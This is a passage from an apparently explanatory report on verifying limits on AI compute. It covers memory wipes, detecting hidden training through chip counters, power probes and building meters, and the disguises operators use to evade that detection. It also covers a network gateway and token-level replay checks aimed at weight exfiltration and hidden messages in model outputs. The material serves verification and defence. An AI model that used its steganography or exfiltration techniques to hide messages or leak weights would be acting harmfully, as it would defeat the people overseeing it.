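The sampling formula for records applies here too. If the operator holds back a share f of the memory, each question has a probability f of landing on missing data. A question takes only microseconds, so the inspector can ask a million. If all the answers are right and on time, she can rule out any hidden share above 0.0003 percent at 95 percent confidence. On a server with eight H200s, that is about 3 megabytes of the chips' fast memory.

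This assumes that inspectors can always recognise a late answer. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a very fast solid-state disk takes at least 3,000, so a disk is easy to recognise. Another server's memory is harder to recognise, because fetching data from it over a fast data-centre network takes only 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. Cankaya estimates that this delay is about ten times the normal variation in response time, provided that the timing device is right at the server's network connection and the software avoids unnecessary delays. To his knowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated the distinction in practice.

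The cable between neighbouring racks adds almost no delay, so distance doesn't help the inspector as it did when she was locating chips. Nearly all of the delay comes from network equipment. If she can't place a timing device at every server, she could disconnect the network during the test. She could also test all the connected machines at once, so that none has room to hold data for another.

The idea has precedents in computer security. Cankaya cites a method that fills a device's free working memory so that any malicious program has to move to slower storage, where the delay reveals it. Applications to AI are at an early stage. One online research note, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, credits the memory exhaustion idea to other researchers and warns that the note itself probably contains major errors.

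### What would a wipe cost?

The engineering company Amodo Design has run initial experiments on H200s. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, estimates from these that wiping a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks, wiping one GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would therefore take up 14 percent of the machine's time with disks and 0.4 percent without them. For an operator with 100,000 chips, losing 14 percent of the time is equivalent to losing 14,000 chips.

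A wipe that left out the disks would be much less useful, because a hidden training run could save its weights there and continue afterward. Operators might accept monitored servers without disks of their own, with storage in a separate area that inspectors check differently. Flash disks also have spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

A successful wipe shows that the memory held nothing else at that moment. It doesn't show what the machine did an hour earlier, but it does interrupt long jobs. If inspectors wiped every machine weekly during a ten-week training run, the operator would have to move the unfinished model out of the cluster and back in about nine times. For a model with 100 billion weights, that means transferring at least 200 gigabytes each way, even if the operator saved only the weights, in a compact format. Inspectors would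 have a good chance of detecting such transfers with network taps.

Wipes do nothing against a hidden job that is short and needs no stored results. They also do nothing against an operator who runs a declared model for an undeclared purpose, since the model's weights are supposed to be in memory anyway. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect.

The inspector could also ask timed questions during normal work about data the operator says are in memory. That would need software that can handle many kinds of data without slowing the machine much, and no such software exists yet. Cankaya treats memory tests as an optional addition to network taps.

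### Comparing the work with the machine

A chip can be busy and still have most of its arithmetic units idle. When a language model writes an answer, the chip reads all the weights from memory for each new token but does only about two operations with each weight. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With 16-bit weights, it must handle roughly 300 requests at once to keep its arithmetic units occupied. If it handles 30, the units do about a tenth of the work they could, although a log of chip-hours would show the chip as fully in use.

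Resource accounting tries to measure this unused capacity. Cankaya's overview proposes simulating the operator's hardware, including how full its memory is, how much data it moves and how much arithmetic it does. Inspectors would compare the simulation with what the machine produced, in tokens for inference or weight adjustments for training. The overview says other researchers are working on this but haven't yet published results.

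An operator could add unreported requests to a batch. The chip has already read the weights, so an additional request takes little extra time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the rounding errors in a model's output carry information about how the chip did the work. An additional request changes the batch size, which often alters the last digits of the other results. If an exact replay with the reported batch size doesn't match, the report was wrong.

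In Cankaya's experiments, exact replay worked except with a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Changing the batch size usually altered the results, but it made no difference when the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. When the model was generating text, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results. When the results are identical, exact replay can't reveal an additional request in the batch.

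The content of the other requests never affected the result, so an inspector who replays one request may learn how many others ran beside it, but not what they were. The operator's records therefore have to include every request so that she can sample from them. The paper doesn't cover the wider simulation of memory and data traffic, or separate jobs that run between batches.

### Filling idle time with provable work

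Since a fully occupied machine has no room for undeclared work, a pact could require operators to fill idle time with work they can prove they did. Proof-of-useful-work schemes aim to make this work valuable instead of wasting electricity on arbitrary puzzles. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that these schemes prove only that a machine did at least a certain amount of declared work, so the inspector has to work out separately how much more it could have done.

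Under the capacity limit in their formula, bringing β down to 0.059 without a power meter would require the proven work to take up 97 percent of the chip's published peak. Their matrix multiplications on the A100 reached 79 percent, which would leave a β of about 0.42. Much of the remaining capacity is probably unusable for the operator too, because no program keeps every part of a chip busy. The inspector could instead base her calculation on the best speed anyone has achieved, but then an operator with a faster secret program would have time left for undeclared work.

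*PoSME* (2026) describes a related problem in a scheme unrelated to AI inspections. The scheme proves that a computer carried out a long chain of sequential memory operations, but not how long they took. Specially built hardware, which nobody currently sells, might do them about 1.3 times as fast. Such a machine would finish an hour's work in about 46 minutes, leaving 14 minutes free.

The inspector would also have to know which machine did the work. An operator with undeclared chips could use them to produce the proofs while its declared chips did something else. Tight deadlines and control over the network connections would make this harder, as with the memory tests.

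## Can model training be passed off as ordinary use?

An operator can account for every chip-hour and still lie about what kind of work the chips did. The simplest lie, used in the example for claim 1A, is to train a model and record the hours as inference for a chatbot. An inspector could expose this by replaying the records, but she would need the operator's code, data and weights. Her job would be easier if she could recognise training from its physical effects alone.

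### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model. Each group calculates gradients from its own share of the examples. The groups then exchange and average their gradients, use the result to update their copies, and start the next step. No group can continue until it has the average, so all the chips compute and wait at the same times. Their power swings therefore add up instead of averaging out, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers Coupling Job Scheduling* (2026) points out.

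The power swings are large enough to worry grid operators. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power draw drops by about 80 percent almost at once when the chip pauses to communicate, and estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes a shallower dip of about 30 percent. It models cycles of two-thirds of a second to two seconds, with computing taking up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle.

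Inference lacks this regular rhythm. Serving software adds and drops requests after every token, so the amount of work changes from step to step, and new prompts cause short bursts of power use at random moments. Copies of a model that serve different customers also don't need to wait for each other.

Three research groups tested how well an inspector could use these differences, each with a sensor further from the chip than the last. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read counters built into the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the chip's power cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

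| Study | Sensor | Data | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, read once a second | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models | 100% on new runs; 98.2% on the whole collection, disguised runs included | 43–87% on the hardest unseen disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | 1,610 recordings from one H200 | 97% | At least 99% for three unseen disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
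| Kimpson and colleagues | Building power meter, 20 readings a second | Simulated | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia chips continuously report their utilization, memory use, power draw, temperature and clock speeds. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings during training, inference and other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They computed 166 statistics for each 30-second stretch and used them to build a random forest, a classifier that takes a majority vote among several hundred decision trees.

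Scher and Thiergart expected such a classifier to do worse on another country's chips and software than on the data its builders collected. They suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code so they could record what known jobs look like at the site. Rahman and Tajdari's results are more encouraging, since their classifier was over 99 percent accurate on each chip model they had left out of its training data. But all nine chip models came from Nvidia, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to Huawei's chips.

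The classifier also wrongly labeled about 3 percent of the stretches without training as training. At that rate, a compliant chip would set off about 88 false alarms over the 2,880 half-minute stretches in a day. An inspector would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises over five rounds, each time inventing new ways to hide training and then retraining the classifier on them. The 20 families of disguise included uneven use of the chip, lower memory use, imitation of other work and mixing training with inference. A classifier trained on no disguises missed one family completely, but a classifier trained on a family always recognised it. Detection of previously unseen disguises matters most to an inspector, and it averaged 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent when attackers who had a copy of an earlier classifier are included.

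Detection rates for the five hardest families ranged from 43 to 87 percent. The attackers with a copy of the classifier got the lowest rate by training a small add-on to an existing model (fine-tuning) amid a lot of inference. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training a large model, so hiding it is a minor problem for a FLOP limit. It would matter more for a pact that forbids adding dangerous skills to finished models. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, though the researchers never used more than eight.

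All these results assume that the operator can't falsify the counters. In a side experiment with a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari measured power at the wall socket as well. Some disguises kept the main processor so busy that the machine drew 180 to 230 watts more than the graphics chip reported. For ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the gap was 68 to 80 watts. A second sensor may therefore detect a disguise that the first one misses.

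### A probe on the power cable

If the inspector owns the probe, the operator can't rewrite its readings. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded an H200 for five seconds at a time while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it was not trained on.

A single chip has no others to wait for, so the classifier wasn't using the shared rhythm. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update at the end of a step, when the chip changes the weights and draws less power because memory speed limits the work. Accuracy was still about 95 percent with 38,000 readings a second, so the probe doesn't need its full speed to detect this.

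Gargiulo and Kulp then tested the classifier on four disguises, leaving each one out of its training data in turn. It still caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, but it caught the fourth, again a small add-on trained amid inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. When the classifier had seen every disguise but not the language model, it caught 86 to 100 percent of cases. It therefore has more trouble with new disguises than with new models.

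Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip of an optimiser update raised the 48 to 88 percent to at least 98 percent. But the researchers wrote the rule for that disguise, so the lower figures better indicate how the method would perform against one they hadn't anticipated. They also compare their results with a score of 98.2 percent for the chip counters on unseen disguises, but Rahman and Tajdari report 92.2 percent for that test.

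The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered a disguise that doubled training time and doubted that the slowdown would deter a determined state.

Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and their largest model had 21 billion weights. Their inference recordings covered the reading of prompts but not the writing of answers, which takes up much of a chatbot's working time. Inspectors would also need access to every chip they wanted to monitor, and probably a continuous presence on site.

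### A meter for the whole building

One meter on a building's power supply is easier to install and guard than thousands of probes. It can detect a rhythm in power use that thousands of chips share, though not a single chip's optimiser update.

In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main job gets 90 percent of the computing equipment's peak power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is inference at a compliant site and training at a cheating one. The detector therefore has to recognise one big training run among small permitted ones.

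A perfectly regular run would show up as a peak at a single frequency. In practice the frequency varies, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested link can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. A conventional test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of the steady runs, but only 59 percent when the frequency varied by 0.1 hertz (cycles per second) and 23 percent when it varied by 0.4 hertz.

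Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method for following a moving frequency from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It has four steps:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. Divide each value by the frame's median and take the logarithm. Call the result L.
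4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.

The score is

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / 36

A swing 20 times as strong as the median contributes ln 20, or about 3, to a path's score. If the rhythm moves to the next frequency, following it subtracts 1, so the path still gains. In ordinary inference the strong values are scattered, and the penalties for jumping between them cancel much of the gain. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly. For one simulated inference trace, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

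With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of compliant windows, the tracker caught every run whose rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 hertz. At 1.5 hertz, the largest wander tested, it caught 96 percent. An idealised test given the exact statistics of both kinds of trace caught every run, so a better detector could add at most four percentage points.

The meter does not need to be sophisticated, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection dropped to 32 percent with readings averaged over a full second, because that smooths out a one-second cycle. An ordinary billing meter would be useless because it typically records energy over many minutes.

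### What does it cost to hide the rhythm?

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knows exactly how the detector works. They tested eight disguises, which alter the timing of the steps, move the rhythm to another frequency, reshape the power curve or mix the run with other work. The tracker caught at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of the 46 settings tested. Two of the other three inserted idle time, which hid at most 24 percent of windows and made training take more than two and a half times as long.

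The only disguise that worked well was varying the amount of work in each step. One form hid 55 percent of windows and another hid 73 percent, and neither slowed the chips down.

The operator pays in learning instead. Each step averages the gradients from a batch of examples, and larger batches give diminishing returns. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, a step on B examples makes the fraction

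B / (B + N)

of the progress that a perfect gradient would give, where N measures how much the examples disagree. If N is 1,000, a step on 1,000 examples achieves 50 percent and a step on 4,000 achieves 80 percent. The larger step uses four times the computing for 1.6 times the progress, so a schedule with very uneven steps wastes a lot of work.

In a test on a small language model with 30 million weights, the form of disguise that hid 55 percent of windows needed 267 percent more computing to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. The form that hid 73 percent needed 93 percent more, and tuning the training settings to suit the disguise reduced this only to 81 percent.

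These penalties may not carry over to large models. For the form with the larger penalty, the formula predicts 53 to 184 percent, depending on N, but the measured penalty was 267 percent. Even if the 93 percent penalty holds for large models, a major government could afford the extra computing. On the 4,000 H100s from the earlier example, a run of about ten weeks would take 19. The extra nine weeks may matter more than the cost, because the inspector would have nearly twice as long to notice the training.

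### Why a day of readings changes the result

A tracker that misses a hidden training run in 73 percent of five-minute windows can still detect it over a day, which contains 288 windows. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a compliant site sets off about three alarms a day, while a hidden run sets off about 78.

Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows with a running total. For each window they calculate p, the share of compliant windows that score at least as high. They then multiply the total by

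1 / (2√p)

A window with p = 0.5 is unremarkable and multiplies the total by 0.71. One with p = 0.0025 multiplies it by 10. At a compliant site these factors average one, so if the windows are independent, the total has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching 1,000. The inspector can therefore watch for as long as she likes and raise the alarm if it does. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the total reached 1,000 three times.

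Against the disguise that hid 55 percent of windows, the test caught 68 percent of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Against the stronger disguise, it caught 44 percent within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day.

A day of watching misses some hidden runs because each run keeps its own basic rhythm all day, and at some rhythms the disguise works in nearly every window. If every window had the same 27 percent chance of detection, a day would be more than enough to catch every run. The monthly checks had the same problem, where some hiding methods always worked and repetition didn't help. Of the 200 simulated runs with the stronger disguise, about 26 went undetected through the day. For 25 of them, the running total wasn't growing on average, so more days of watching wouldn't have helped.

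The 87 percent detection rate is also an average over random rhythms. An operator that had practised on a copy of the site would choose a rhythm that was harder to detect, so its chance of escape could be well above 13 percent. A more thorough version of the tracker, which adds up all possible paths instead of taking the best one, raised detection in single windows only from 28 to 36 percent.

### Batteries and innocent rhythms

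None of these traces came from a real data centre, because operators keep such measurements private. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published figures for chips and data centres. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference and haven't checked it against measured traces. If real inference is more regular than their model, compliant sites will set off more alarms.

Real training may also be too slow for the tracker, which searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights took 6.2 seconds per training step. A published power trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment has its largest dips about every 22 seconds. Inspectors could use longer frames to search for slower cycles, though Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

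Batteries could hide the rhythm from the meter without slowing training. Jensen and colleagues designed a battery system for server racks that spreads a sudden 80 percent drop in power over 30 seconds or more. Nvidia builds power smoothing into its GB200 systems, a technique it describes with Microsoft and OpenAI in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Both are meant to protect the grid, so an operator would have an innocent reason to install them. The inspector could put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which must charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, she needs a meter in every rack.

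Other kinds of work can have a regular rhythm too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a program unrelated to AI, a power controller and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Classifiers that used the tracker's score or other features of the power trace labelled all five as training in at least 97 percent of traces. Running a model over a large batch of documents might have the same effect. The example pact also permits training runs below its limit, which have the same rhythm as forbidden ones. To tell them apart, the inspector needs to know a run's size, which the total energy bounds only loosely.

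### Slow links between groups of chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inference could continue, because a pod can hold a whole model and only text has to go in and out. Training across pods would be extremely slow, because the pods would have to exchange gradients.

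Llama 3.1 has as many gradients as weights, and at two bytes each the gradients come to about 810 gigabytes per training step. By comparison, a pod running inference reads an estimated 40,000 tokens a second at 17 bits each, or about 85 kilobytes a second.

| What a pod sends or receives | Data rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| All gradients, every 6.2 seconds | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Gradients compressed 100-fold, every 100 steps | 13.1 megabytes per second |
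| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Text for inference | 85 kilobytes per second |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much data as inference. Splitting the model's layers among the pods, so that they exchange intermediate results instead of gradients, would not help the operator much. Scher and Thiergart estimate that even with 100-fold compression, training would run at 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training. A pod of 128 H100s working alone would need about six years to reach the example pact's limit.

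The limits would cause practical problems. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly allowing fast connections, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to check the data sent over these connections, because pods could also use them to exchange training results. Images and video may need more bandwidth than the limit allows, and each pod might need a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart still rate the feasibility as high and think the equipment could be ready in less than two years.

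### Training that rarely communicates

Developers have their own reason to reduce communication, since it lets them train one model on chips in several places. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. A model with 150 million weights performed about as well as in ordinary training when the groups trained for 500 steps between exchanges. A model with 1.1 billion weights performed slightly worse than in ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, although only in fine-tuning.

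Scher and Thiergart allow for a 100-fold saving from each method and multiply the two, which they admit is imprecise. This gives the second row of the table. Under the proposed limit, each exchange would then take about 18 hours instead of ten minutes, and training would still be about 100 times slower. Another 100-fold saving would remove that slowdown, and inspectors couldn't tighten the limit much in response without obstructing inference. The experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used small models, so it is hard to judge how close a state could come to such a saving today. Scher and Thiergart expect to have to adjust the limits as methods improve.

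This kind of training would also be harder to detect from outside the building. The chips in each group still work in step, so the group's power use rises and falls regularly, but the groups are no longer synchronized with each other. If the timing of 100 equal groups drifts independently, their combined power swing is only about ten times that of one group, instead of 100 times. A meter on each group would solve this, but it would require many more meters.

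Kimpson and colleagues did not test DiLoCo. The closest case they simulated was a run with an irregular, drifting rhythm, which their three classifiers caught in 47, 59 and 100 percent of traces. DiLoCo should affect chip counters and cable probes less, because every chip still goes through the same training steps, but nobody has tested them on this kind of training.

### When training is mostly inference

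In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. By the rule of thumb given earlier, inference takes two FLOP per weight for each token, and training on that token takes six. If the developer trains the model on all of its output, a quarter of the operations are inference.

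The share of chip time can be much higher, because writing text leaves many of a chip's arithmetic units idle. If writing text is a fifth as efficient as training, it takes up 62 percent of the time. If the developer also discards nine out of ten attempts, it takes up 94 percent.

None of the three detection studies tested reinforcement learning. While a model is writing its attempts, it produces no gradient exchange or optimiser update to detect. The remaining 6 percent of the work might run on a small separate cluster. In the simulations of the building meter, a compliant site devotes 5 percent of its peak power to small training jobs, so a cluster of that size might not stand out on the meter. Sensors on individual chips could still find it, if the inspector had them on the right machines.

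Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that slow links between pods wouldn't prevent this kind of inference either, because the attempts are only text. The slow links would still hinder reinforcement learning, since the pods regularly need updated weights, and sending a full set for a model of Llama's size takes 75 days. But a developer who uses a fixed model to write training data for another model doesn't have that problem.

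A pact could count inference that produces training data towards the limit, as the EU's AI Act does for synthetic data generated to improve a model. Inspectors would then have to distinguish it from inference for customers, although the chips do the same thing in both cases. They would need to know who requested the text and where it went.

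## Can the results of undeclared work leave the data centre unseen?

Power meters can miss some hidden work, and reinforcement learning can look much like serving customers. An inspector who can't rule out a hidden job may still be able to make it worthless to the operator by keeping its results inside the building. She can then focus on the cables that leave the data centre, which are far fewer than the chips.

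### How long does it take to smuggle out a model?

A finished model is much bigger than anything a chatbot normally sends. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an average message is 2 kilobytes, roughly a page of text. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a terabyte, the size of 500 million such messages. The table shows how long it would take to leak out a model of this size, and a 100-megabyte add-on of the kind that fine-tuning can produce.

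| Leak rate | 2-kilobyte message | 100-megabyte add-on | 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Under a second | Under a second | 2.2 hours |
| 40 megabits per second | Under a second | 20 seconds | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | Under a second | 13 minutes | 3 months |
| 5 kilobits per second | 3 seconds | 44 hours | 51 years |
| 1 kilobit per day | 16 days | 2,200 years | 22 million years |

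The simplest defence is a hardware limit on the total data leaving the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for developers who want to protect their models from the most capable state hackers, proposes such a limit as a backstop in case detection fails. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

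A big chatbot service has to send out a lot of data. If 200,000 chips each write 2,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token, the text alone comes to about 6.8 gigabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in about 20 minutes. A hard limit on outgoing data might work for a research cluster with few users, but for a busy service the inspector has to check what the data contains.

### Following one packet out of the building

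Cankaya and colleagues' network taps are part of a larger design, the Secure Gateway Device, through which all traffic between the data centre and the outside world would have to pass. Suppose that a customer has asked a chatbot a question and the model has written the first token of its answer. The server wraps the token in about 200 bytes of standard text and sends it off as a packet, with a header that works like the address label on a parcel. The packet then goes through these steps:

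1. The gateway overwrites the header fields that the sender could have chosen freely.
2. It holds the packet for a moment and releases it on a fixed schedule.
3. It hashes the contents, usually together with those of neighbouring packets, and sends the hash to the inspector over a separate fibre, which the operator can watch through an optical splitter.
4. The operator stores the contents and notes which questions and answers the hash covers.
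5. If the inspector later picks that hash, the operator sends the stored material to a secure verification site. The site reruns the model, rebuilds the packets and compares their hash with hers.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Hashing every packet separately would take more storage, while a single hash for a month's traffic would force the inspector to rerun the whole month's work to check it.

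If 100,000 chips each write 2,000 tokens a second, the operator would have to store at most about 1.26 million terabytes a year. The disks would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. The estimate assumes that every token travels in its own packet, so putting several tokens in each packet could reduce the storage needed by orders of magnitude.

A stolen terabyte would be less than a millionth of that traffic. The inspector would need about 3.8 million random checks, chosen by volume, to have a 95 percent chance of hitting it. But if each check covers 150 tokens, a single chip working at the same speed could rerun them all in a little over three days.

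### Messages in the packaging

Checking the contents of packets isn't enough, because the operator could hide a message in how it sends them. Computer scientists call hiding one message inside another steganography. In a 1984 paper, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons imagined two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. A passive warden can only read the letters, while an active warden rewords them without changing their meaning, which destroys any code in the choice of words. The gateway rewrites packets for the same reason.

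Headers contain several numbers that the sender may choose. One of them, the port number, identifies the connection a packet belongs to, and often any unused number will do. A sender can convey one bit by choosing between two port numbers. At 1,000 connections a second, this amounts to about 10 megabytes a day, and choosing from the full range of some 28,000 temporary port numbers conveys almost 15 times as much.

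The warden can't simply set every such field to a fixed value, because some have to be unpredictable to keep outsiders from hijacking the connection. It therefore needs random numbers, and whoever supplied them could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues have both sides supply them. Each side's device picks a number, and both commit to their numbers before either reveals one. The warden combines the two by writing 1 where the binary digits differ and 0 where they agree, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. If either number is random, so is the result, and neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in advance and the warden uses them in strict order, so nobody can save a convenient one for a particular packet.

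The operator can also encode a message in the gaps between packets, much as in Morse code. The gateway removes the gaps by collecting packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds and sending them out together. The operator could still vary the number of packets in each batch, which on a 100-gigabit-per-second line conveys up to 19 bits per batch, or 1,900 bits per second. The order in which packets for different customers leave could convey far more. The warden would therefore fix both the order and the number of packets per connection, leaving the operator to choose only when to open and close connections.

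Third, the operator could hide results in the light that carries data through the fibre. Ordinary equipment reads a signal from the light's brightness and would miss a second signal in its polarisation or phase. The gateway blocks anything hidden this way because it reads only the data and retransmits them in new light.

### What still gets through the gateway?

Cankaya and colleagues don't expect to stop all hidden data from leaving. By far the largest remaining channel is the text the model produces, which they estimate could carry about 40 megabits per second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in under three days, although the hidden data would make up only about one part in 16,000 of the outgoing traffic.

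Faked breakdowns are a much smaller channel. At the failure rate of Meta's training run, 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. If each one cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can convey at most 13 bits, which adds up to roughly a kilobit a day. An operator could send more by faking more failures, but inspectors could compare its failure rate with the usual one.

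Nobody has built the device in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while the storage estimate assumes traffic of about 320 gigabits per second. That gap is probably less serious than it looks, because engineers have built active wardens for lines of 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to time-stamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

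The gateway stops results from being exported but doesn't prevent the hidden work itself. It also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, since customers may type whatever they like. Unverifiable data inside the packets, such as chip temperature readings, would need separate rules. The design also depends on someone guarding the building, because the gateway can only check traffic that passes through it.

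### Hidden messages in a model's answers

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. If the inspector doesn't know the seed, she can't tell whether the model picked a token at random or the operator chose it to send a message, because both give plausible text. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each pick could convey up to 17 bits, though much less if the text has to read naturally.

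If the operator has to record the seed, a trusted computer can work out which token the seed should have produced. In the *DiFR* experiments, over 98 percent of tokens matched. Rounding differences caused the mismatches, and those positions usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. Checking is also faster than writing, since a chip can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can produce one.

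Rinberg and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on leaks. They score each token by how likely rounding alone was to produce it. They call a token with a poor score suspicious if it is among the model's few most likely tokens, and dangerous if it isn't. They then count how many tokens would have passed at each position, because a choice among n acceptable tokens conveys at most log₂ n bits. If one position in 50 has two acceptable tokens and the others have only one, the text can convey at most 0.02 bits per token.

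They tested the method on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum of 17 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights from a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Cankaya and colleagues' figure of 40 megabits per second comes from the same result, multiplying about 0.1 bits per token by the 400 million tokens a second that a cluster of 200,000 chips writes. The method therefore protects less as the operator's output grows.

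It is less clear how often the method wrongly flags honest operators. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. Even at 0.01 percent, the method would flag about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers if the rate applies independently to each token.

*DiFR* shows that 300 tokens of output were enough for such checks to recognise, almost perfectly, a model whose weights had been cut to four bits each. The closest case to a hidden message was a simulated fault that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. A message sent that way would carry at most 0.01 bits per token. The checks detected the fault in a Llama model, but the main measure missed it in Qwen3-30B-A3B when honest operators could use different types of chip. Giving more weight to rare, large mismatches restored good detection.

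### Adding up the evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how an inspector should combine the scores of many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) began by testing a rule that raises the alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, this rule flagged at least 98 percent of honest streams on every model. It also missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed.

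They then built a test that keeps a running total over whole answers, similar to the one for building power meters. It checks whether mismatches occur too often at positions where the seed left a clear winner, since rounding can rarely overturn those. Counting answers with a mismatch would be useless because between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contain at least one. The test caught the attacker who lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers and raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated honest streams per model.

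Under a pact, however, the attacker would know the seeds, because the operator's own chips use them. The results against such an attacker varied widely. The last column of the table shows each leak rate applied to the full output of the 200,000-chip cluster.

| Model | Leak (bits per token) | Streams caught within 250 answers | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% | 6 to 7 days |
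| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% | 9 days |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% | 5 days |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% | 7 to 8 days |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, whose honest replays disagree more often, which makes a leak easier to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to attribute this to the design itself. Checking far more than 250 answers would help an inspector only if the leak pushed the mismatches above the level that the test accepts as honest noise. To set that level, she would also need honest traffic from the same model and equipment, and the operator has an incentive to make that traffic noisy.

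Exact replay would remove this cover, since each seed would then allow only one token. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for one of its leading models that gives identical results at any batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. The seeds would have to come from the customer or from the jointly chosen random numbers, because an operator free to choose seeds could use them to choose among answers. Even then, replay wouldn't expose a declared model that the operator had trained to reveal secrets, because the replay would give the same answer.

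### Ways around the cables

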